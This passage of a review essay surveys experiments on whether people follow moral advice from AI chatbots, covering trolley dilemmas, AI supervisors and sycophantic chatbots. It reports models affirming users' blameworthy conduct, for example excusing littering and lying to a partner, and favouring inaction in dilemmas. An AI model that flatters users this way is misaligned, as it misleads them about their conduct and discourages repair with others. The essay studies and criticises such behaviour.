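|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% | 55 |
| December 2022 | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| May 2023 | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
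| May 2023 | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The second experiment closely replicated the first. Removing the argument did not weaken the advice from either source. For ChatGPT, the gap was 11 points wider without an argument, though that could easily be chance. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it gave reasons (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they did not follow it more often.

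Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are distressing, so people take any advice as an easy way out and find reasons for it afterwards. As evidence, they compare people who followed ChatGPT's advice with people who followed identical advice from the moral advisor. Those who followed ChatGPT thought it had less moral authority but found the advice more plausible, at 4.31 against 3.79 when it came with an argument. The researchers infer that people who had deferred to a mere chatbot justified this to themselves by deciding that it had argued well.

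But the people whom ChatGPT persuaded may have been more impressed by the argument in the first place. Krügel and colleagues reply that this could happen only if random assignment had failed. However, random assignment makes the full groups comparable, and this comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice. *Justification optional*, the published version of the study, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

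The experiment did not measure distress or relief. The trolley problem is also a poor test of whether arguments matter, because its arguments are short and familiar, and the question "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" already contains one of them. A recommendation without an argument may be enough to remind people of the reasons behind it, so participants may have weighed arguments that they supplied themselves.

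Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied more ordinary dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 for it online. In the last of three experiments, 663 people in the UK gave their own judgment on a dilemma of this kind, tried out a chatbot, and then read its supposed advice to take the selfish option. For some, the advice came with an argument that mentioned fair market value and what the extra $100 could pay for. Others got a neutral summary of the facts with it, and the rest got absurd reasons, including a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

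The sensible reasons persuaded people no more than the neutral summary did. In those two groups combined, judgments moved about 8 points toward the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Absurd reasons moved judgments about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this.

People followed a recommendation that came without reasons even when the decision was about $100 and a laptop, which few people would agonize over. These results count against the idea that people accept any advice to escape a painful choice. They also didn't accept just any advice. Landes and colleagues think that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it unless something is obviously wrong. Through this kind of selective rejection, people would catch a chatbot that had started to talk nonsense.

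Rejecting absurd reasons would not catch the errors that matter most for the argument from scale. A model that has learned a moral mistake in training will usually give fluent, sensible-sounding reasons for it, as ChatGPT did here for breaking a promise to an uncle. If people compared the reasons for a recommendation with their own, advice with good reasons should have persuaded them more than advice with none, but in these experiments it didn't. An experiment that compared sound reasons with subtly flawed ones would test more directly whether people evaluate the reasons they are given.

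People also gave little weight to the chatbot's past performance. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on problems of their own choosing. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give some of them useless advice. For example, it suggested daily interpretive dance to one person whose teammates were not doing their share of the work. People who had received useless advice trusted the chatbot much less, but its later advice on a moral question changed their judgments about as much as it changed everyone else's. A user who has seen a chatbot make several foolish mistakes may therefore be just as likely to accept the next one if it sounds reasonable.

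### Arguments against a judgment already made

In the American trolley experiments, people saw the advice before they gave a judgment. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked for a judgment first, then had ChatGPT argue against it. They tested 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan. Each person rated the sacrifice in both trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite side. The participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

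In the switch dilemma, 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment, and in the bridge dilemma 37 percent did. Everyone received advice that contradicted their own view, so these figures measure pass-through directly. They are close to the average of 0.38 for ChatGPT in the first American experiment. About two-thirds of participants kept their original judgment, which is substantial resistance, but if a million people who judged a case correctly changed their minds at the same rate, more than 300,000 would end up wrong. The overall rate also combines people who abandoned a right judgment with people who corrected a wrong one, so it can't show whether participants were more likely to change a wrong judgment than a right one.

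The study had no comparison groups who heard the argument from a human or simply answered twice, so some of these people might have changed their minds without ChatGPT. When an experimenter repeats a person's answer and then plays an objection, the person may also take this as a hint to revise the answer. A dissertation by Wolff provides part of the missing comparison. In it, people's decisions became much less stable when advice opposed their first choice, and advice from humans and from AI had comparable effects.

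The study may understate how much a chatbot can influence people's moral judgments, because its participants watched a recording and could not argue back. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss dilemmas with a live chatbot, and the resulting shifts in their moral inclinations lasted at least two weeks.

Older people reversed their judgment somewhat more often than the students (39 versus 23 percent in the switch dilemma and 41 versus 32 percent in the bridge dilemma), though the overall difference could be chance (p = 0.08). Tamura and colleagues also measured how far people moved along the scale, and older people moved reliably further only in the switch dilemma. In the bridge dilemma, the older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all of the cognitive tests than those who did not. The effect of age is hard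 to separate from that of unfamiliarity with the technology, since 84 percent of the students had used a language model before, compared with only 12 percent of the older group.

Neither trust in AI nor previous use of a language model predicted who would reverse their judgment. Ikeda also found no link with trust. These findings, and the useless chatbot's success in persuading people, suggest that warnings about AI may not strengthen the filter, because people may come to trust chatbots less but follow their advice as much as before.

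How sure people were of their own judgment mattered more. Those who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to give way in both cases, and low confidence had the same effect in the switch dilemma. In Ikeda's study, people who generally worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say that the advice had changed their answer. This fits the idea that people use advice to escape a decision, because those who struggle with it have the most to gain from handing it over. But sensible people would also behave this way if they treated advice as evidence and gave it more weight when they had little else to go on.

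People who ask a chatbot for moral advice may be easier to sway than the participants in these studies. Many of the participants had a firm opinion, and none had asked for help.

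## Experiments in which people resisted machine moral advice

In the trolley experiments, people followed ChatGPT about as readily as an unnamed moral advisor. Other experiments have found that people object to machines in moral roles, trust them less than humans who give identical advice, and obey them less at work. These results are the best evidence that human judgment filters AI moral advice, but some of the experiments measured only people's opinions of machines, not how people responded to a machine's instructions.

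### Opinions about machines that decide

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies on whether people find such decisions acceptable. In the first, 242 people in the United States and Canada each read about a new car model in which either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make life-and-death decisions. They rated how appropriate this was on a five-point scale. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Later studies found the same aversion to machines that made parole, medical and military decisions, and it persisted when the decision turned out well. Bigman and Gray attribute it partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

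These ratings are stated attitudes toward a machine that acts alone. Nobody in the car study received advice, so nobody could reject it. The gap is wide partly because almost everyone approves of human drivers. The program's 2.80 is just below the scale's midpoint of 3, which suggests that people were lukewarm about it rather than strongly opposed.

The aversion weakened in the seventh study, in which the machine only advised and a human made the final decision. Many people evidently feel that advice leaves the decision to the human, so a human check makes machines more acceptable to them whether or not it catches any errors.

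### Trust in an artificial advisor

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) report four experiments on moral advice with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first experiment, 1,008 participants read dilemmas such as whether a man should smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding with him in a cellar. After giving their own judgment, they read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI. The advisor either endorsed the killing for the greater good or opposed it because killing is wrong. Participants then rated how trustworthy the advisor was, whether they would trust it on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed its advice.

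People trusted the AI less than the human when both gave advice in the same words, and they were more willing to blame someone who followed the AI's advice. The effect on trust was modest, with a standardized coefficient of 0.12 in this experiment and 0.29 in a second one with 1,030 people. Trust in the AI advisors still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale. Whether people already agreed with the advice predicted their trust much better than whether it came from a machine.

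Participants were also wary of utilitarian advice. In the first experiment, they distrusted advisors who endorsed killing someone as a means of saving others, but not those who endorsed diverting a danger toward one person. In the second, they also distrusted advisors who put strangers before people closer to home, such as one who recommended giving money to a malaria charity instead of helping to buy a guide dog for a child at the donor's son's school. Human advisors also lost trust when they gave utilitarian advice. Once Myers and Everett accounted for participants' own views, endorsing a killing reduced trust in human advisors more than in AI ones, perhaps because people expect machines to reason in a utilitarian way.

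Some findings suggest that people are usefully cautious about moral advice from AI. When people agreed with a human advisor, they tended to expect to agree with that advisor again, but they were more likely to treat agreement with an AI as a fluke. Someone who sees the agreement as a fluke has a reason to judge each new answer on its merits.

In the last experiment, 377 people compared four advisors on whether an office worker should kill a colleague to stop an armed man from blowing up the building. One advisor always said yes and another always said no. A third said no when the killing would save five people but yes when it would save a thousand. The fourth said yes only when the office worker was a woman. People trusted the fourth advisor least, which was good judgment because the worker's sex is irrelevant to the question.

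Participants could see the inconsistent advisor's answers side by side, but a user who asks a chatbot one question gets one answer and can't tell whether it would have changed for a man. Correlated errors are even harder to catch by comparing answers, because a model that makes the same moral mistake every time will look consistent. Myers and Everett found that participants agreed least with the advisor that always said yes, but still trusted it more than the inconsistent one.

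All of these measures are stated attitudes or guesses about future behavior. In the first two experiments, participants judged each dilemma before reading the advice and never judged it again, so the results can't show whether the advisor they distrusted changed their minds.

### Instructions from an AI supervisor

*Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people. In the first, 491 people imagined that they worked in human resources and had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old child. After they proposed a figure, their supervisor, who was either a senior specialist or an AI program called CompNet, told them to cut Williams's pay by $4,151 on the grounds that single parents miss more work. Participants then made a final recommendation,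 and the researchers measured how far it had moved from the first.

Lanz and colleagues calculated pass-through by dividing how far each person moved their dollar figure by the gap between their first figure and the supervisor's. It averaged 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. The pay cut was imaginary, so the experiment measured what people intended to do.

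The fourth experiment came closer to measuring actual behavior. Its 320 participants believed they were recommending a real bonus of up to a dollar for another participant, an unemployed single parent. A human or AI supervisor told them to recommend 8 cents because single parents of young children are often tired or distracted. Pass-through was 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Participants could also earn up to 20 cents for accurately predicting their partner's performance, so some may have treated the supervisor's claim as information instead of simply obeying.

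In these two experiments, people followed the AI about a quarter less than the human. This resistance persisted when people thought somebody's money was at stake. But an AI supervisor that people follow three-quarters as much as a human one does the same total damage if it has a third more subordinates, and a company can put one program in charge of thousands of people.

People sometimes resisted a human's advice as much as a machine's. In the third experiment, they followed a human supervisor who lacked empathy and foresight no more than they followed the AI (0.26 and 0.27). They followed a human who had plenty of both more often (0.42). In the second experiment, people thought an AI with a humanlike voice and supposed emotions had more of a mind than a robotic one, but they followed both equally. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people resist machines because machines seem mindless.

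Every supervisor in these experiments gave a bad instruction, so the experiments can't show whether people would have followed good ones more readily. *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors than human* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) tested supervisors who recommended good deeds. Participants imagined working for a company and said how much they would give or do, before and after the supervisor's advice, so their answers measure intentions rather than actions. Xu and colleagues used the same formula as Lanz and colleagues, so their results can be roughly compared.

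| Experiment | What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues, first | Cut a single parent's pay by $4,151 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Lanz and colleagues, fourth | Give a single parent a bonus of 8 cents | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1a | Volunteer 416 hours a year | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1b | Walk 14,000 steps a day for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
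| Xu and colleagues, 2 | Give 5,600 yuan to a colleague in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Xu and colleagues, 4 | Give 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |

(The 1.02 is above 1 because some people went past the recommended sum.)

The differences between human and AI supervisors in the last four rows are between 0.30 and 0.37 standard deviations. The first difference is shaky because it fell just short of significance once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

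### Why people follow advice they distrust

The resistance in these experiments is relative. People can trust a machine less than a human and still trust it a good deal, which partly reconciles these results with the high uptake in the trolley experiments. Everett also worked on the laptop experiments, in which useless advice damaged people's trust in a chatbot but hardly reduced its later influence. A low trust rating is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will follow the advice.

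The supervisor's power also matters. Xu and colleagues argue that people follow a human boss partly because they worry about what the boss thinks of them, and that they worry less about being judged by an algorithm. In their third experiment, 272 people decided how much of a bonus to donate to disaster relief. Among the half who were told that the supervisor would include the donation in a personal evaluation, pass-through was 0.72 with a human supervisor and 0.50 with an AI one. There was no reliable difference in the other half, whose donations would not count toward an evaluation, or in the experiment as a whole.

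The trolley results fit this explanation. An anonymous human advisor on a screen has no more power over an online participant than ChatGPT does, so participants had no extra reason to please the human. Someone who consults a chatbot alone at home has no such reason either. But fear of evaluation can't be the whole explanation. In the one experiment that measured it alongside several rival explanations, it accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in how people responded to the human and the AI.

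A chatbot also seems more human than "Algorithm CyBer", the AI supervisor in another of Xu and colleagues' experiments. CyBer's advice to volunteer at a children's home had a pass-through of 0.42. This rose to 0.62 when the AI was called Archie and introduced itself in the first person, close to the human supervisor's 0.72. Today's chatbots, like Archie, have names and talk in the first person by default. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people tended to find a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited a competent-sounding one with more moral capacity, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. People who distrust a utilitarian machine in the abstract may therefore respond differently to one whose tone suits the situation.

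The participants in these experiments did not choose their advisor. In ordinary life, people who strongly object to moral advice from machines can choose not to ask for it, which limits the spread of a model's errors by reducing the number of people it advises. But the people who do ask are probably less averse to such advice than the average participant, so the experiments may overstate how much chatbot users resist it.

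### Whether the resistance is selective

Myers and Everett's first two experiments are the most direct test of whether people discount AI advice uniformly, because human and AI advisors each argued both for and against the utilitarian option. The trust penalty for being an AI was about the same in either case. Evidence of a difference was weak in the first experiment (p = 0.059) and weaker in the second (p = 0.129). At most one of two opposite recommendations can be right, so a similar penalty for both can't do much to separate good advice from bad.

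The workplace experiments suggest the same thing. In the table, replacing a human supervisor with an AI reduced pass-through by 23 and 28 percent for the discriminatory instructions and by between 30 and 49 percent for the good deeds, so the reduction was, if anything, larger for good advice. In the invented example of the million people, a uniform discount of a quarter would reduce both the harm and the average benefit by a quarter.

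The table does contain a sign of selective rejection. Whether the supervisor was a human or an AI, people moved further toward the good deeds than toward the discriminatory instructions. They may have held back because they recognized that penalizing a single parent was wrong. If so, they filtered the instructions as defenders of human judgment expect, and the content of an instruction mattered more than its source. But the two sets of experiments used different participants, sums and requests, so other explanations are possible. The good deeds also aren't clear cases of right advice. Volunteering 416 hours a year means giving up eight hours every weekend, and declining to do that isn't obviously a moral mistake.

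Distrust of utilitarian reasoning is also selective about the style of argument. In a University of Kent article, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on whether people "feel comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning the AI uses", not only on accuracy. This discomfort would protect people from a model that was too ready to sacrifice one person for others. It would also turn them against the advice to give to the malaria charity, which could save many children's lives. People who filter advice this way reject wrong advice more often than right advice only if the style of reasoning they distrust is wrong more often than the one they trust.

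People may also expect AI to make a different mistake from the one it tends to make. In the last of Myers and Everett's experiments, 48.5 percent of participants picked the advisor that always endorsed the killing as the one most likely to be an AI. Yet *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favored inaction over action in moral dilemmas and said "no" more often than "yes". In the dilemmas about killing, refusing to act is the non-utilitarian answer, and Myers and Everett's participants most trusted the advisor who always gave it. If a model wrongly advised people to do nothing in such a case, their distrust of utilitarian machines would not help them notice the error.

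## Chatbots that side with the user in a quarrel

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose what the machine would recommend, regardless of what the participant already thought. In ordinary use, a chatbot often tells people what they hope to hear. This tendency to agree with or affirm the user regardless of merit is called *sycophancy*, and it becomes a moral error when the user has treated someone badly and the model approves. People's convictions offer little protection here because the bad advice agrees with them, even though those convictions seemed the best reason to expect people to catch bad moral advice.

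Most of the evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March. The 2025 preprint of the same title gives further details of the methods.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave each model 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as a plan to lie about having mailed some documents. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were at fault. They report that, on average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

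These percentages are evidently gaps in percentage points, so the difference is larger than it sounds. On the requests for advice, models approved of what the user had done or planned in about 87 percent of the answers that took a clear side, compared with 39 percent for the human advisers, who were Reddit users and professional columnists. But most answers took no clear side, and the researchers left those out. When every answer is counted, the preprint's figures work out at 25 percent explicit approval for the models and 12 percent for the humans, with explicit disapproval at 3 percent for the models and 19 percent for the humans. Much of the models' sycophancy is therefore a lack of criticism, which a user is unlikely to notice.

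For the Reddit test, the researchers selected posts whose top-voted comment blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases when they had to answer with only a verdict, and in 56 percent when they could write freely. One poster had left bags of trash hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. The Reddit commenter replied that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

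This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers picked only cases where the top comment disapproved of the poster. That selection guaranteed a human approval rate of zero, while a model answering at random would have cleared the poster half the time. Separating sycophancy from ordinary disagreement would require knowing how often the models blamed posters whom Reddit had cleared, or whether they switched sides when the other person told the story. The advice requests are better evidence because the researchers did not select them by what the human adviser had said.

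Models differed widely on the harmful actions. Among answers that took a side, approval ranged from 22 percent for Qwen to 71 percent for DeepSeek and averaged 47 percent. On the advice requests, approval was at least 77 percent for every model. Someone who consults a second chatbot may therefore get a different answer about forging a signature but will probably get the same reassurance about an everyday quarrel.

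### What approval did to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit quarrels. In one, the poster tells his family at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an answer that either cleared or blamed them, wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and rated how right they had been and how far they should make amends. The researchers also varied the answer's tone (warm or machine-like) in the first experiment and its stated source (a person or an AI) in the second.

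In the third experiment, each of the 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own life that was very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for the rest. It was polite and empathic in both cases. When the researchers gave the same conversations to unmodified commercial models, those models approved about as often as the approving version did, so that version did not greatly exaggerate how commercial models behave.

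The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like answer | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, answer from a "person" or an "AI" | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

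The groups received opposite advice, so dividing the gap between their ratings of how right they felt by the six points between the ends of the scale gives an estimate of average pass-through, much as it did for the trolley problem. This assumes that approval pushes people toward 7 and disapproval toward 1. The estimates are 0.34 and 0.26 for the imagined quarrels and 0.17 for the real ones, compared with 0.38 for ChatGPT's advice about pushing the stranger off the bridge. The smaller effect on people's real quarrels gives some support to the idea that they filter advice better when they know things the model doesn't, although they had also had more time to make up their minds.

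The effect on making amends in the live chat was modest. The percentages in the table imply averages of roughly 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after approval, both above the midpoint of the scale. Even after eight rounds of being told they had done nothing wrong, participants on average leaned slightly toward making amends.

### An error the user agrees with

Participants rated the approving answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than the disapproving ones. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the approving AI 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Reddit had blamed the poster in the imagined quarrels, so by Reddit's standard, participants there preferred the answer that misled them about their conduct. If people give less weight to an answer because it is unwelcome, they will discount good advice whenever they are in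 the wrong.

A chatbot's wording can make its approval hard to recognize. Stanford (2026) reports that models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. When a user admitted that he had pretended to be unemployed for two years to his girlfriend, the model wrote that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

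There is only weak evidence for the suggestion in Stanford's account that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. When participants in the live chat wrote down their impressions, 7 percent of those with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8 percent of those with the disapproving one. The rest didn't mention objectivity, and some may well have noticed that the chatbot was on their side. The disapproving chatbot wasn't objective either, since its instructions were to find fault whatever the user had done.

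Noticing a chatbot's flattery may not be enough to resist it. Anat Perry, a social psychologist, wrote a commentary on the study called *In defense of social friction* (2026). She says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that people see more of these subtle flattering comments the longer they work with a model, and that the comments make them feel good. In Cheng's second experiment, participants trusted an answer less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their judgments just as much. Participants who considered the adviser objective were more strongly affected.

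The approving chatbot also rarely suggested how the other person might see things. Fewer than 10 percent of its messages did so, a far smaller share than for the disapproving chatbot. Users tell the story from their own side, so an adviser who adds nothing from the other side leaves them with the account they started with.

This differs from the errors considered earlier, in which a model gives everyone the same wrong answer. Every copy of a sycophantic model tends to side with the user, so the verdict changes with the person asking. Two sisters who have fallen out can consult the same chatbot and each come away feeling justified. Their mistakes look different but have a common cause, which affects everyone who asks the model about a quarrel.

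Friends might still change the user's mind, if the user talks to them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 592 people discuss a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked them about discussing it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, people felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough, and they expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. The effects were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), but they weaken the check that friends provide after the user's own judgment.

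### From approval to training

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. In a common procedure, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and companies then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people rate approving answers higher, the chatbot learns to approve more. Satisfied users come back and supply more ratings, which are used to train the next version.

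In this loop, users who are pleased with bad advice fail to report the error and help to spread it by giving the advice a good rating.

The experiments support the beginning of the loop, since participants rated approving responses more highly and said they would return for more. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on those ratings, and they say only that such training has "likely already" shifted models toward appeasement. The ratings came from paid participants answering a questionnaire, so ratings from real conversations would be a better guide to what companies can learn from their users.

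Whether the loop keeps going depends on how much approval people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared a chatbot about as sycophantic as typical commercial models with one instructed to be more so. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This is compatible with people liking a chatbot that takes their side, since they may still find it tiresome when it overdoes it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. Public complaints can also reduce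 flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after users objected to how flattering it was (cited by Cheng and colleagues). The feedback loop may therefore hold models at a profitable level of flattery without making them ever more flattering.

### Whether the user was in the wrong

All of this treats Reddit's verdict as correct, but that verdict is only the label in the top-voted comment, which can rise to the top even if readers are divided. People also post on the forum because they are unsure, so the cases are harder than most. For the imagined quarrels, the researchers chose posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with Reddit. In one, a poster who had married into a rich family gave her cousin's 14-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, and the girl's mother was furious at being outspent. Many people would call the gift thoughtless at worst, though the poster who announced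 the pregnancy is easier to fault.

As in the trolley experiments, the gap between the groups exists regardless of who was right. But the claim that sycophancy made people's judgment *worse* relies on the verdicts about who was at fault. That claim is weakest for the live chat, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either party might have been right, and nobody established who was.

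Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human comparison in a July 2026 letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng points out that highly rated online comments may not represent how people respond to each other in real life, where they are likely to flatter too. He adds that a less sycophantic chatbot might also seem less empathic, which might make people less willing to use it.

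Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had compared the models with outsiders who had no stake in the quarrel, since people often expect an AI to be neutral. The results held when they used the judgments of paid online workers instead of Reddit users'. They concede that it is an open question whether models flatter users more than friends do. Friends may be kind, but they sometimes know the other person and have to live with the consequences of their advice.

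### The missing group without advice

None of the three experiments included people who received no advice. The published paper says that talking to a sycophantic AI "reduced" willingness to make amends, but the experiments show only that people were less willing after approval than after condemnation. The approving chatbot may have made people complacent, or the disapproving one may have made them feel guilty about conduct they had reason to defend. As in the trolley experiments, one therefore can't calculate pass-through separately for approving and disapproving advice.

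Many people who describe a quarrel to a chatbot already believe they are in the right. Approval can't mislead them much further, so the main harm is that they miss criticism that might have changed their minds. Approval could harm people who had doubts more, because it may remove the doubts that would have led them to apologize.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison. They found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues, who include Cheng and Lee, made that comparison in a further study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to a neutral one. Part of the effect in Cheng's experiments may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot. But if people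 take neutral answers as approval, both groups may have felt vindicated, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that got no advice, though they did not study quarrels. Their 1,500 participants made choices in 30 tasks, most of them for real money, such as deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot flattered people and gave 63 percent more arguments for their first leaning than against it. Even so, it moved their choices away from that leaning. The gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected the gap to widen. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the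 effect but did not reverse it, and the results for moral tasks were no different from the rest.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot also gave people useful information, which outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can still do more good than harm, but it may not carry over to quarrels. A chatbot can explain the rules of an investment task to a user who has misunderstood them, but its information about the other person in a quarrel comes from the user.

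The experiments also don't show what people went on to do. The measure of willingness to repair combined agreement with three statements, that one should apologize, do something to make things better, and change certain aspects of oneself. People often believe they should apologize and then don't. In the live chat, the conflict was in the past, and some participants may have settled it long before. The closest measure of behavior was the message participants wrote in the imagined quarrels, in which 75 percent apologized or admitted fault after reading disapproval and 50 percent after reading approval. But they were writing to an imaginary person, and the instructions asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which encouraged them to repeat the verdict they had just read.

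Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they reported spending no less time with other people.

### Whether newer models flatter less

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

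Anthropic reports slightly less unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition in Claude Opus 5.5 than in its predecessor, Opus 5. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), the company's automated audit scored the models at 1.60 and 1.77 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, after roughly 4,000 investigations of each. But the company was grading its own models, and the audit might not catch a calm answer that leaves out the other person's side of a quarrel.

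Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the interface that programmers use, whereas most people use an app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two routes for four newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly on Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed. As its title indicates, flattery differs between the routes, so a test through the programmers' interface may misjudge how much ordinary users receive.

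## A British trial of whether people act on chatbot advice

Most of the experiments described so far recorded only people's judgments or what they said they would do. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, followed up with participants weeks later and asked what they had done. They ran a randomized trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

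The trial began in July 2025 with 2,302 UK residents from an online panel. Their demographics broadly matched the census. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions on the topic, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or had been bullied at work. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight groups, people discussed a personal problem. GPT-4o's hidden instructions for these groups differed in whether they stressed safety and professional best practice, asked for specific steps, and included the participant's personal details. In the ninth group, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the advice.

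### What the control group reveals about self-reports

In the eight advice groups, 75.6 percent of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the control group, where nobody had been discussing a problem. Some people in the control group probably did follow a suggestion, because GPT-4o kept making them even when the subject was hobbies, and suggestions such as trying a new board game are pleasant to follow. Others may have misremembered, wanted to please the researchers, or counted something they were going to do anyway. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that memory and the wish to look good can distort such reports. The same distortions presumably affected the advice groups, so 75.6 percent is not the share of people whose behavior the chatbot changed.

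The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure that share either. People with a personal problem received more advice than people with a hobby, which gave them more chances to follow some of it. Suppose people have a one-in-five chance of acting on each suggestion, and say yes if they act on at least one. Then 59 percent of people who receive four suggestions will say yes, and 74 percent of people who receive six. These numbers are invented, but they show that a gap of about this size could arise even if people took advice about their problems no more seriously than advice about hobbies.

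No group went without advice altogether, so pass-through can't be calculated here either.

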